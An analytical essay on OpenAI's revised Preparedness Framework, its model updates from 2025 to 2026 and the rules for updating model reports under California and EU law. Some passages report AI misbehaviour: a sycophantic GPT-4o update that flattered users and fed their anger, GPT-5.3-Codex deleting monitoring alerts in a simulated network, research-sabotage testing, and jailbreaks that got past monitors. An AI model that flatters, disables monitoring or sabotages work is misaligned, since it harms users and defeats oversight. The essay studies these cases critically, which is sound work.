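There is still a case for rerunning the tests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that policymakers need results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can be misleading. They found that leading companies rarely tested both versions. A high score with safeguards in place proves that something is wrong, although a low one proves little because a jailbreak may still get around them. If a model with safeguards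 gave useful answers to 2% of dangerous questions before an update and 15% afterwards, OpenAI would know that the update had weakened the model's refusals. The test is automated, so OpenAI could run it on every update with little effort and rely on jailbreak attempts for stronger evidence.

OpenAI also made gradual change harder to see by removing the Low and Medium ratings. It said these levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description of Medium, which had been the limit for deployment, although OpenAI had never had to enforce it. Mowshowitz missed the old ratings because they helped him compare models and let readers see all the results in one chart. Under the new system, a series of updates could take a model from harmless to just below High without changing its official status.

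### The clause on rivals' releases

A new section of the 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It could then adjust the safeguards in that area only if it met three conditions:

- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
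- OpenAI would publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the change showed that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause mentions Critical systems, but it permits weaker safeguards, not an unprotected release, and the limit on overall risk would be hard for such a model to meet.

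Two of OpenAI's usual critics liked the clause. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to say so publicly and provide evidence was better than none. He added that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the clause created good incentives as long as everyone agreed on what was dangerous. He wanted OpenAI to name the other company and explain what it had done. He also wanted a trusted third party to confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the rival's and that its protections included all of the rival's and more. Otherwise, two companies could each call the other reckless.

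The third condition prevents an endless race. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and a reckless company releases a dangerous model at 4 while OpenAI and its other rivals are at 9. OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 4. If every company had the same clause, the reckless one would have nobody below it to use as an excuse. But all the others could end up at 5, so the least careful company would in effect set the standard for the industry. That would depend on how strictly they applied the limit on overall risk. Each could reason that its own model added little to an existing danger, though together the models might add a lot.

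OpenAI didn't specify when an adjustment would end, so every later update in the same category could have the weaker safeguards, even after the rival had fixed its model.

### What the framework requires and what it only allows

Coggins and colleagues tried to analyze the 2025 framework more systematically. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to describe what objects let people do. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. The researchers sorted passages about the chief executive, the SAG and the board's safety committee by strength, from allowing an action to requiring it. To judge the framework's coverage, they compared it with the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalog based on more than 1,600 risks from earlier research.

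By their count, OpenAI requests some evaluation for three of the 24 types and some research for three more. It only allows evaluation of the other eighteen, including discrimination, misinformation and overreliance on AI. They concluded that the framework demands no evaluation and encourages OpenAI to deploy models with medium capability for severe harm.

The count of three out of 24 is accurate but is weak evidence about safety. OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms only, and the paper lists many other problems that OpenAI tested for in o3 and o4-mini, including bias, hallucinations and jailbreaks. The researchers found no demands largely because they reserve the word for requirements that nobody can work around. "Encourages" also seems too strong a word for deploying models with medium capability. OpenAI stopped requiring a rating for that level, which is closer to allowing such deployments,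 and it had already allowed them in 2023.

The researchers acknowledge that they studied one version of one company's framework, considered only three groups of decision-makers and did not systematically examine how regulation or competition affects them. Their results therefore can't show whether the revision loosened anything, though applying their method to both versions could. In their terms, OpenAI requested audits in 2023, but in 2025 it only allows itself to decide that outside testing is warranted. The wording on fine-tuned test models also became less demanding for most releases.

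### Was the revision an improvement?

Goldman and Kahn report that several experts praised OpenAI for publishing the update voluntarily and welcomed its clearer risk categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. Even Adler was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

Stein-Perlman judged the new version "clearly better", but "underspecified and totally inadequate". He thought OpenAI now had a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together, and he approved of the wide coverage. The 2023 framework had a single sentence about preventing a model from causing a catastrophe on its own initiative, and the new one has a section on safeguards against this. He doubted these safeguards would work, because OpenAI planned to rely partly on observing how models behave in tests, and a scheming model might act dangerously so rarely that it never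 did so during testing.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, called the revision a step backwards overall. But he credited OpenAI for being open about how little the document commits it to, which he thought much better than making promises it didn't intend to keep.

The two critics agree about most of the weaknesses, including leadership's freedom to ignore the rules. They differ partly because Stein-Perlman gives little weight to promises he believes OpenAI never kept, such as the audits and the fine-tuned test models. That fairly describes OpenAI's conduct up to April 2025, but an unkept promise still has some value while it remains in force, because employees, journalists and board members can ask why the company hasn't kept it.

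## How OpenAI handled its updates, April 2025 to July 2026

After OpenAI adopted the 2025 framework, it released new or changed models every few weeks. It published full safety results for the largest releases, shorter addenda for some others, and only a few lines in its release notes for the rest. The table covers thirteen releases.

| Date | Release | What changed | Safety document | New Preparedness results | Level assigned |
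|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | New model | None | None published | None given |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | New reasoning models | Full card | All three categories | Below High |
| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Further post-training | Release note | None published | None given |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | o3 with more thinking time | Release note pointing to the o3 card | None published | Same as o3 |
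| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | New models with published weights | Full card | All three, plus tests after hostile fine-tuning | Below High |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | New model family | Full card | All three | High for biology |
| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 with extra training for coding | Addendum | Cybersecurity | High for biology, carried over |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | New versions of GPT-5 | Addendum | Cybersecurity and self-improvement | High for biology, carried over |
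| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | New coding agent | Full card | All three | High for biology |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 adapted for coding | Addendum | Yes, including cybersecurity | High for biology |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | New coding agent | Full card | All three | High for biology and cybersecurity |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | New everyday model | Full card | Yes, including biology | High for biology and cybersecurity |
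| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | New model family | Full card | All three | High for biology and cybersecurity |

Most small updates are missing from the table. Between January and May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced four changes to the style or personality of its Instant models, the quick everyday models in ChatGPT. One made the model use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe". Few people would want OpenAI to spend weeks on biology tests for a change that small.

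OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found o3 and o4-mini below High in every category. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the models, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges but none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI later used o3 as a reference point for other releases, so a mistake about o3 could have affected decisions about those releases too.

OpenAI relied on o3's test results most directly for o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer. It referred users to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same, but it also advertised o3-pro as better than o3 at mathematics, science and coding. The framework calls for testing at the highest-capability settings, so the o3 tests would cover o3-pro only if they had allowed a similar amount of thinking. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether they had.

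### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on 14 April 2025. As Goldman and Kahn reported, the company published no safety report because it didn't consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model.

The 2025 framework came out the next day, and the 2023 one didn't require a card, so OpenAI broke no promise by releasing GPT-4.1 without one. But the new framework did apply on 14 May, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, for all users. That day, it said both models had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and put detailed results on a new web page, the Safety Evaluations Hub, but it mentioned no Preparedness evaluations.

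The best argument for OpenAI compares GPT-4.1 with o3. OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 as an alternative to o3 for simpler coding. A model weaker than o3 at everything relevant would also be below High, so it would have no plausible chance of reaching a threshold and the framework wouldn't cover it. This argument is reasonable if o3's rating was right, though Stein-Perlman had doubts about that rating for biology.

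But OpenAI could have published the argument with the model, in a paragraph with a few supporting scores. It did roughly that for GPT-5.1 seven months later. Without such a paragraph for GPT-4.1, readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had compared the two models on dangerous capabilities or had assumed that a model outside the frontier was safe.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company advertised better problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with subtle changes to how the model responded.

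The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates of this kind. Staff ran automated tests of coding, mathematics, chat and personality. Internal experts used the model to judge whether it felt right, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Staff ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user could do directly, and then tested the model with a small number of real users.

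OpenAI checked for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only in "potentially frontier models". This matches the coverage rule in the 2025 framework and suggests that a routine GPT-4o update would normally have had no Preparedness tests.

The automated tests looked good and the users in the trial liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. OpenAI launched the update anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

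The cause was a combination of changes. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had tried to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

None of this brought the update under the Preparedness Framework. Sycophancy isn't in a Tracked Category, so it has no High threshold. The framework covers incremental updates whose capabilities increase unexpectedly, and a model can become much more flattering without becoming better at biology or hacking. OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the framework ten days before the update. Keeping it would probably have made little difference, because the old category measured how well a model could change people's minds, and this model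 mostly told people what they already wanted to hear.

It would be wrong to blame the framework for missing a problem it wasn't written to catch.

But OpenAI could miss a dangerous gain in capability in the same way it missed this problem. Staff had tested each change separately, seen good overall scores, and given too little weight to the experts who sensed something was wrong.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Five weeks later it had to withdraw another minor update, which was meant to adjust the length of o4-mini's answers. OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content within a week, but only after the new version had reached users.

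### Publishing the weights of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both are text-only reasoning models that people can run and customize on their own machines. OpenAI can't monitor how people use these copies, ban a user or restore an earlier version.

Under the framework's rule on elicitation, OpenAI was supposed to fine-tune the models during testing because it planned to release the weights.

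In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers described trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges as an agent in a coding environment. They then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

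The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, which was below High for biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This was a much harder test than OpenAI gives to models that stay on its servers, and few attackers have comparable skill or computing power. Its main weakness is that OpenAI's researchers had to finish before the launch, while anyone with a copy can keep improving the model for years using better data and methods. If someone eventually succeeds, OpenAI can reassess the model but can't recall the copies.

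The comparison with o3 also left little room for error, because ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had treated as High for biology in July, was only somewhat better than o3. If OpenAI had rated o3 too low in April, it might have been wrong about gpt-oss as well.

Such a mistake would have been hard to repair with safeguards, because attackers can fine-tune an open model to remove its trained refusals. If an open model had been rated High, OpenAI might have had to keep its weights private, rather than add protections as it can for a model on its own servers.

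### What OpenAI carried over between versions of GPT-5

OpenAI treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High for biology as a precaution. It kept this rating for later versions and did not have to settle whether they had reached the threshold. The evidence was still mixed in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex and the models OpenAI compared it with all scored below the median expert on fixing laboratory protocols.

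Carrying over a High rating is cautious, because a mistaken one leads only to unnecessary safeguards. Carrying over a finding that a model is below High is riskier, since the next version may be more capable. OpenAI mostly avoided this for cybersecurity by retesting each GPT-5 version in the table that it still rated below High.

GPT-5-Codex shows why that was worthwhile. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), the extra training data emphasized a human-like coding style to make the model easier to use. The model also did significantly better than GPT-5 on hacking challenges and simulated network attacks, even though this sounds like the sort of update that could skip a Preparedness assessment. The SAG reviewed the case and found the model was still below High.

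The addendum doesn't cover AI self-improvement, even though GPT-5-Codex was a coding model and coding is a large part of AI research. The SAG may have considered self-improvement internally, or OpenAI may have relied on its finding for GPT-5.

For GPT-5.1, OpenAI covered all three categories in one paragraph. It carried over the High rating for biology. For cybersecurity and self-improvement, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that tests of near-final checkpoints showed no "plausible chance" of reaching High, a phrase from the framework's coverage rule. OpenAI tested the models first and used the results to apply the rule, which is a sensible way around the rule's circularity. But it didn't publish any scores or explain how the checkpoints differed from the released models.

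A week later, OpenAI published a full system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with scores in every category. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) also includes one indicative threshold, 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, which is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. TroubleshootingBench is a set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. The model scored 40% with refusals counted as correct.

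When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers, which works if refusals are rare. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in one biology test, the long-form questions on creating a threat, so this method would give it a perfect score regardless of what it knew. OpenAI was going to keep the model's High rating anyway, but the refusals would matter if it needed to know how far the model was from Critical.

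OpenAI reused safeguards even more than it reused ratings. It applied the biological safeguards it had built for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 to GPT-5-Codex as well. It then copied part of their design for cybersecurity, in which a fast classifier picks out relevant conversations and a slower model judges whether they are dangerous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the first general-purpose model with cyber safeguards, which built on those for GPT-5.3-Codex.

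By mid-2026, OpenAI also gave High ratings to some of its less powerful models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) treats an everyday ChatGPT model as High for both biology and cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* does the same for all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI had also written a separate card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, with the same ratings.

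When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it reassessed them, gave them the same ratings and kept the same safeguards, according to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. OpenAI reused the safeguards only after checking the new versions, which is how the framework should work for frequent updates. By contrast, it announced the May 2026 change to GPT-5.5 Instant's style with only a release note, three weeks after publishing that model's full card.

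### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that this was a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule out that it was High.

The rating required OpenAI to have security controls, protection against misuse by customers, and protection against misalignment if it deployed the model on a large scale inside the company. OpenAI described the first two in the card but did not claim to have met the third requirement.

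The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the alleged violation could also be illegal. Since January 2026, a California law called SB 53 has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and penalties could reach millions of dollars.

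OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it is High for cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted in the card that the framework was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

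The disputed wording is in the framework's table of thresholds. In the safeguards column, the framework calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In the risk column next to it, the framework warns that, in conjunction "with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring could undermine the company's control of all other risks.

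The requirement itself is not conditional on autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and his reading is more natural than OpenAI's. OpenAI's reading still has some support. Under the framework, staff are supposed to match safeguards to the ways a risk could occur, and the only misalignment risk listed for High cyber models depends on autonomy.

The framework further weakens OpenAI's position by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a claim that OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. So it seems that OpenAI should argue in the report that a model lacks autonomy, with evidence for the SAG to review, rather than treat the lack of autonomy as a reason to skip the report. OpenAI acknowledged that its internal monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report because it reviewed the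 model's actions only afterwards and couldn't stop them.

It is also unclear whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it and relied on proxies and expert judgment, including the SAG's. The evidence in the card points both ways:

- Irregular, an outside security lab, gave the model a set of realistic attacks with many stages. It solved none of them.
- The American government's testing center, CAISI, found that the model kept making progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours of work.
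- In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and then completed its task.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to, but rarely deceptive.

The deleted alerts show that the model could sometimes disable monitoring, which is the danger described in the disputed row of the table. OpenAI had told the model to attack the network, so the deletions don't establish that it was misaligned. Apollo also warned that gains like these may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI relied partly on such an argument, but it also had evidence that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

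Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. They can choose their own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as they follow it and are honest about it. OpenAI could have made such a change by clarifying the rule in November 2025, eleven weeks before the release. It predicted then that its models would soon reach High for cybersecurity, and no particular launch depended on what the rule meant.

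The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The question came up again in July 2026, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly applied the same misalignment safeguards to its newer models.

### What outsiders can't check

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report on cyber misuse, with enough detail for readers to disagree with OpenAI's conclusion. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor caught 88.8% of dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests, and found six complete ones. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about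 ten hours.

OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it can detect and ban users who get past the monitor. It ran the 1,375 hours of tests with earlier models, from GPT-5.2 Thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex, and thought the new model would probably not change the results much. This is a clear example of reusing safeguard evidence, and readers can judge it because OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI published much less about the safeguards for most of the other releases in the table.

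The full report contains details that could help attackers, so OpenAI has a good reason to withhold some of it. That reason is weaker for the scores that separate one rating from another. CVE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can consistently break into web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on it and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it wasn't consistent enough. If CVE-Bench was the test it failed, the threshold was between those two scores. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two models differed by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance.

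The models differed much more in OpenAI's simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. But the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not rated High, matched or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in all three of Irregular's main groups of challenges. Irregular ran the two models with different software, which may explain some of the gap. OpenAI hasn't published the SAG's reasoning, which might resolve the rest.

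OpenAI's statements sometimes leave a model's rating unclear. In a November 2025 addendum covering both GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High for biology. In May 2026, it called GPT-5.5 Instant the first Instant model that it was treating as High for cybersecurity and biology. It may have meant the first to be High in both, or the earlier rating may have applied only to GPT-5.1 Thinking. If the earlier rating applied only to Thinking, millions of people were using an Instant model whose biology rating OpenAI had never clearly stated.

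Outsiders know least about the updates that have no card. OpenAI eventually explained how it had reviewed the GPT-4o update, but only because users noticed something was wrong. A small gain in a model's ability to help with a biological weapon would be much harder for users to notice, so it probably wouldn't prompt a similar explanation.

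## Rules for updating model reports under California and EU law

Nolan reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law in February 2026, and that the accusation concerned the 2025 Preparedness Framework. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document about its legal duties, the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF).

This appears to be the first version. OpenAI did not mention an earlier one in the announcement, and the document has no version number or changelog. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated tracker, detected a change to the announcement page in September, but only the formatting changed.

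OpenAI wrote the FGF for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act, together with a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how developers can meet the EU law's requirements. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) had encouraged California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency.

OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But it named the FGF as its official framework under California law. That could make a complaint like the Midas Project's harder to bring, because the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards is in the Preparedness Framework but not the FGF. A complainant could reply that OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, and that California also prohibits misleading statements about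 compliance.

### Covered models and risks

The California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A small model could therefore fall outside this definition and still reach High under the Preparedness Framework. Only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have to publish a framework. The EU rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

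The FGF applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It also applies to some internal use, when the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. The harms it covers can be much smaller than those in the Preparedness Framework. They include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI divides these risks into cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For cyber offense and biological threats, the second and third tiers closely follow High and Critical. Harmful manipulation covers part of the persuasion category that OpenAI removed in 2025, but OpenAI has set no tiers for it and prefers to monitor it after release.

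The EU also defines an update differently. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines under which everything a company develops from one large pre-training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. If OpenAI built GPT-5.1 from GPT-5's pre-training run, GPT-5.1 is legally an update to GPT-5, despite its new name.

### When OpenAI updates a Model Report

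A Model Report gives the results of OpenAI's risk assessment and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. For models subject to the EU Act, OpenAI set out these rules in the FGF:

- **Material change:** OpenAI updates the report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". This could happen because of further post-training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident. OpenAI completes a risk assessment before updating the report.
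- **Six-month check:** OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.
- **Lighter tests:** OpenAI may run quicker evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed. It uses them to decide whether the model needs more safeguards or an updated report.

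California's rule is simpler. Developers must disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before they deploy a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to the law firm Davis Polk. OpenAI does not describe a six-month check for California.

The EU Code is stricter than OpenAI's version of it. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, differs from the FGF on several points:

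| Point | OpenAI's FGF | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Decide whether the report needs an update | Send the AI Office an updated report, unless an exception applies |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities have not materially changed | Capabilities, tendencies and available tools or access have not changed |
| Exception for a successor | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month | The developer will release one in less than a month |
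| Deliberate change that requires an update | No deadline for the report | Finish the assessment and the report before releasing the change |
| Lighter tests | OpenAI may run them from time to time | The developer will run them at trigger points that it has described and justified |

OpenAI calls the FGF a public summary of its full EU framework. The Code requires OpenAI to share the full framework, unredacted, with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The full version may follow the Code more closely than the summary does, in which case the summary makes OpenAI's commitments look weaker than they are.

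The Code's examples of material change also include some cases that the 2025 framework handles poorly. One is an increase in the computing power a model uses to answer, which is how o3-pro differed from o3. Another is a major improvement in testing methods, which could require a new report even if OpenAI had deployed nothing new. A near miss involving another company's similar model can count too.

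The Code requires each Model Report to state the safety margins the developer used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has grounds to update the report. This is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI could write that it considers a model's cyber risk acceptable only while the model scores below 58 on a certain hacking test.

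### The "similarly safe or safer" test

This test compares a model with a "safe reference model", separately for each risk. A full risk assessment must normally have found the reference model's risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The developer must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and have no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

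The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on all the relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer can disregard a minor gain that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as a new tool or a weaker safeguard, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

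A model that passes on every identified risk is exempt from the six-month update. The developer also doesn't have to find independent outside evaluators for any risk on which the model passes. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

The second condition is hard to apply because test scores vary by chance. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference and takes four independent tests. It would score higher on at least one of them about 94% of the time, so the developer needs some allowance for error. But if each score has a standard error of 2 points, a model that is really 3 points better would score no higher on a single test about 14% of the time. The Code therefore also calls for a sufficiently wide safety margin, which makes the condition harder to meet. Developers have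 to choose the sizes of the allowance and the margin themselves.

The rule about reference models should prevent a series of small gains from going unnoticed. If OpenAI skips part of a version's assessment because the version is "similarly safe", the most natural reading is that this version can't be the reference for the next one, because it wasn't fully assessed. OpenAI would have to compare the next version with the last one it did fully assess.

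As an exception, models already on the market when the EU published the chapter in July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment or a Model Report. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a safety report, could qualify, but it would probably be of little use as a reference for newer models because they would score higher.

### A model refreshed every month

In this invented example, OpenAI gives the AI Office a Model Report on 1 February for one of its most capable models. The model is rated High for biology and has a Safeguards Report for that risk. It is rated below High for cybersecurity, with a score of 50 on a hacking test whose indicative threshold is 60. OpenAI updates the model every month and plans to release a more capable successor on 28 August.

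| Date | Change | Hacking score | 2025 framework | FGF and EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | First release | 50 | Automated tests, Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Full risk assessment and Model Report |
| 1 March | Warmer tone | 50 | Not covered | No update |
| 1 April | Coding training | 53 | Probably not covered | Probably no update |
| 1 May | Coding training | 56 | Probably not covered | Update if the 6-point gain since February is material |
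| 1 June | Coding training | 59 | Arguably covered | Update if the 9-point gain since February is material |
| 1 July | Shorter answers | 59 | Probably not covered | No update |
| 1 August | Minor fixes | 59 | Probably not covered | Six-month check, but the successor exception applies |
| 28 August | Successor | – | Covered as a frontier model | Full risk assessment and Model Report |

By June, the model is close enough to the threshold that the 2025 framework arguably applies. Under the EU rules, OpenAI has to consider whether its reasons for accepting the risk still hold. If OpenAI wrote in February that they would hold for any score below 60, it may not need to update the report. If it instead set the limit at 58, it has to finish the update before releasing the June version.

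An update in June would also move the next six-month deadline to 1 December. Suppose OpenAI decides it doesn't need a June update. On 1 August, the model is clearly more capable than in February, so the Code's exception for unchanged models doesn't apply. OpenAI could still use its own version of that exception if it thought a 9-point gain was immaterial. The model probably isn't "similarly safe or safer", because its score is well above the reference score of 50. But the successor is due in 27 days, so OpenAI doesn't have to send an updated report, although the date makes no difference under the 2025 framework.

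If OpenAI decided on 20 August to postpone the successor until October, the Code's exception would no longer apply and OpenAI would owe the AI Office an updated report. Under the FGF, it could say that it had planned an August release when it made the check. OpenAI didn't specify in the FGF whether it would check again after a delay.

The two frameworks differ most clearly on a model that is already High. Suppose the May refresh also made the model much better at helping novices fix failed laboratory experiments. The 2025 framework might not cover the refresh, because OpenAI already has a Safeguards Report for High biological risk. The EU rules have no such exemption. OpenAI itself gives a material gain from further post-training as an example of a reason to update a Model Report, and the Code would require OpenAI to finish the report before releasing the refresh. The refresh might also count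 as "substantially modified" under California law.

That would be difficult on a monthly schedule. The Code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most risks and methods. OpenAI would have to start testing the May version almost as soon as it released the April one. It could save time by reusing the parts of the February assessment that were still appropriate.

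Lighter tests would help OpenAI notice such gains, but in the FGF it doesn't promise to run them on every refresh. In METR's example framework, an imaginary developer runs them after every phase of post-training, before giving a model new tools, and at every doubling of effective compute. OpenAI dropped the last of these triggers in 2025. METR says the example framework doesn't represent its recommendations, but the framework shows that a developer can commit to testing on specific occasions.

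### What OpenAI can no longer decide alone

The most useful addition for frequent updates is a fixed reporting interval, which the 2025 framework lacks. Under the Code, OpenAI has to send a new report after six months or be able to defend an exception.

OpenAI also has to write down its reasons before anyone knows what the next update will do, which makes it harder to dismiss a gain as unimportant afterwards. In the FGF, OpenAI says it uses "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. This partly answers the complaint that the 2025 framework had no safety buffer, but OpenAI doesn't say how large these margins are.

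The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials could notice if OpenAI had graded a test badly. Officials also get a changelog with every update. OpenAI promises to review the FGF at least once a year and to publish the reasons for any material change to it within 30 days.

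OpenAI could face penalties in California of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is small for a company of its size, though a public finding that it broke the law could matter more. The EU Code is voluntary, unlike the AI Act, which is binding. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

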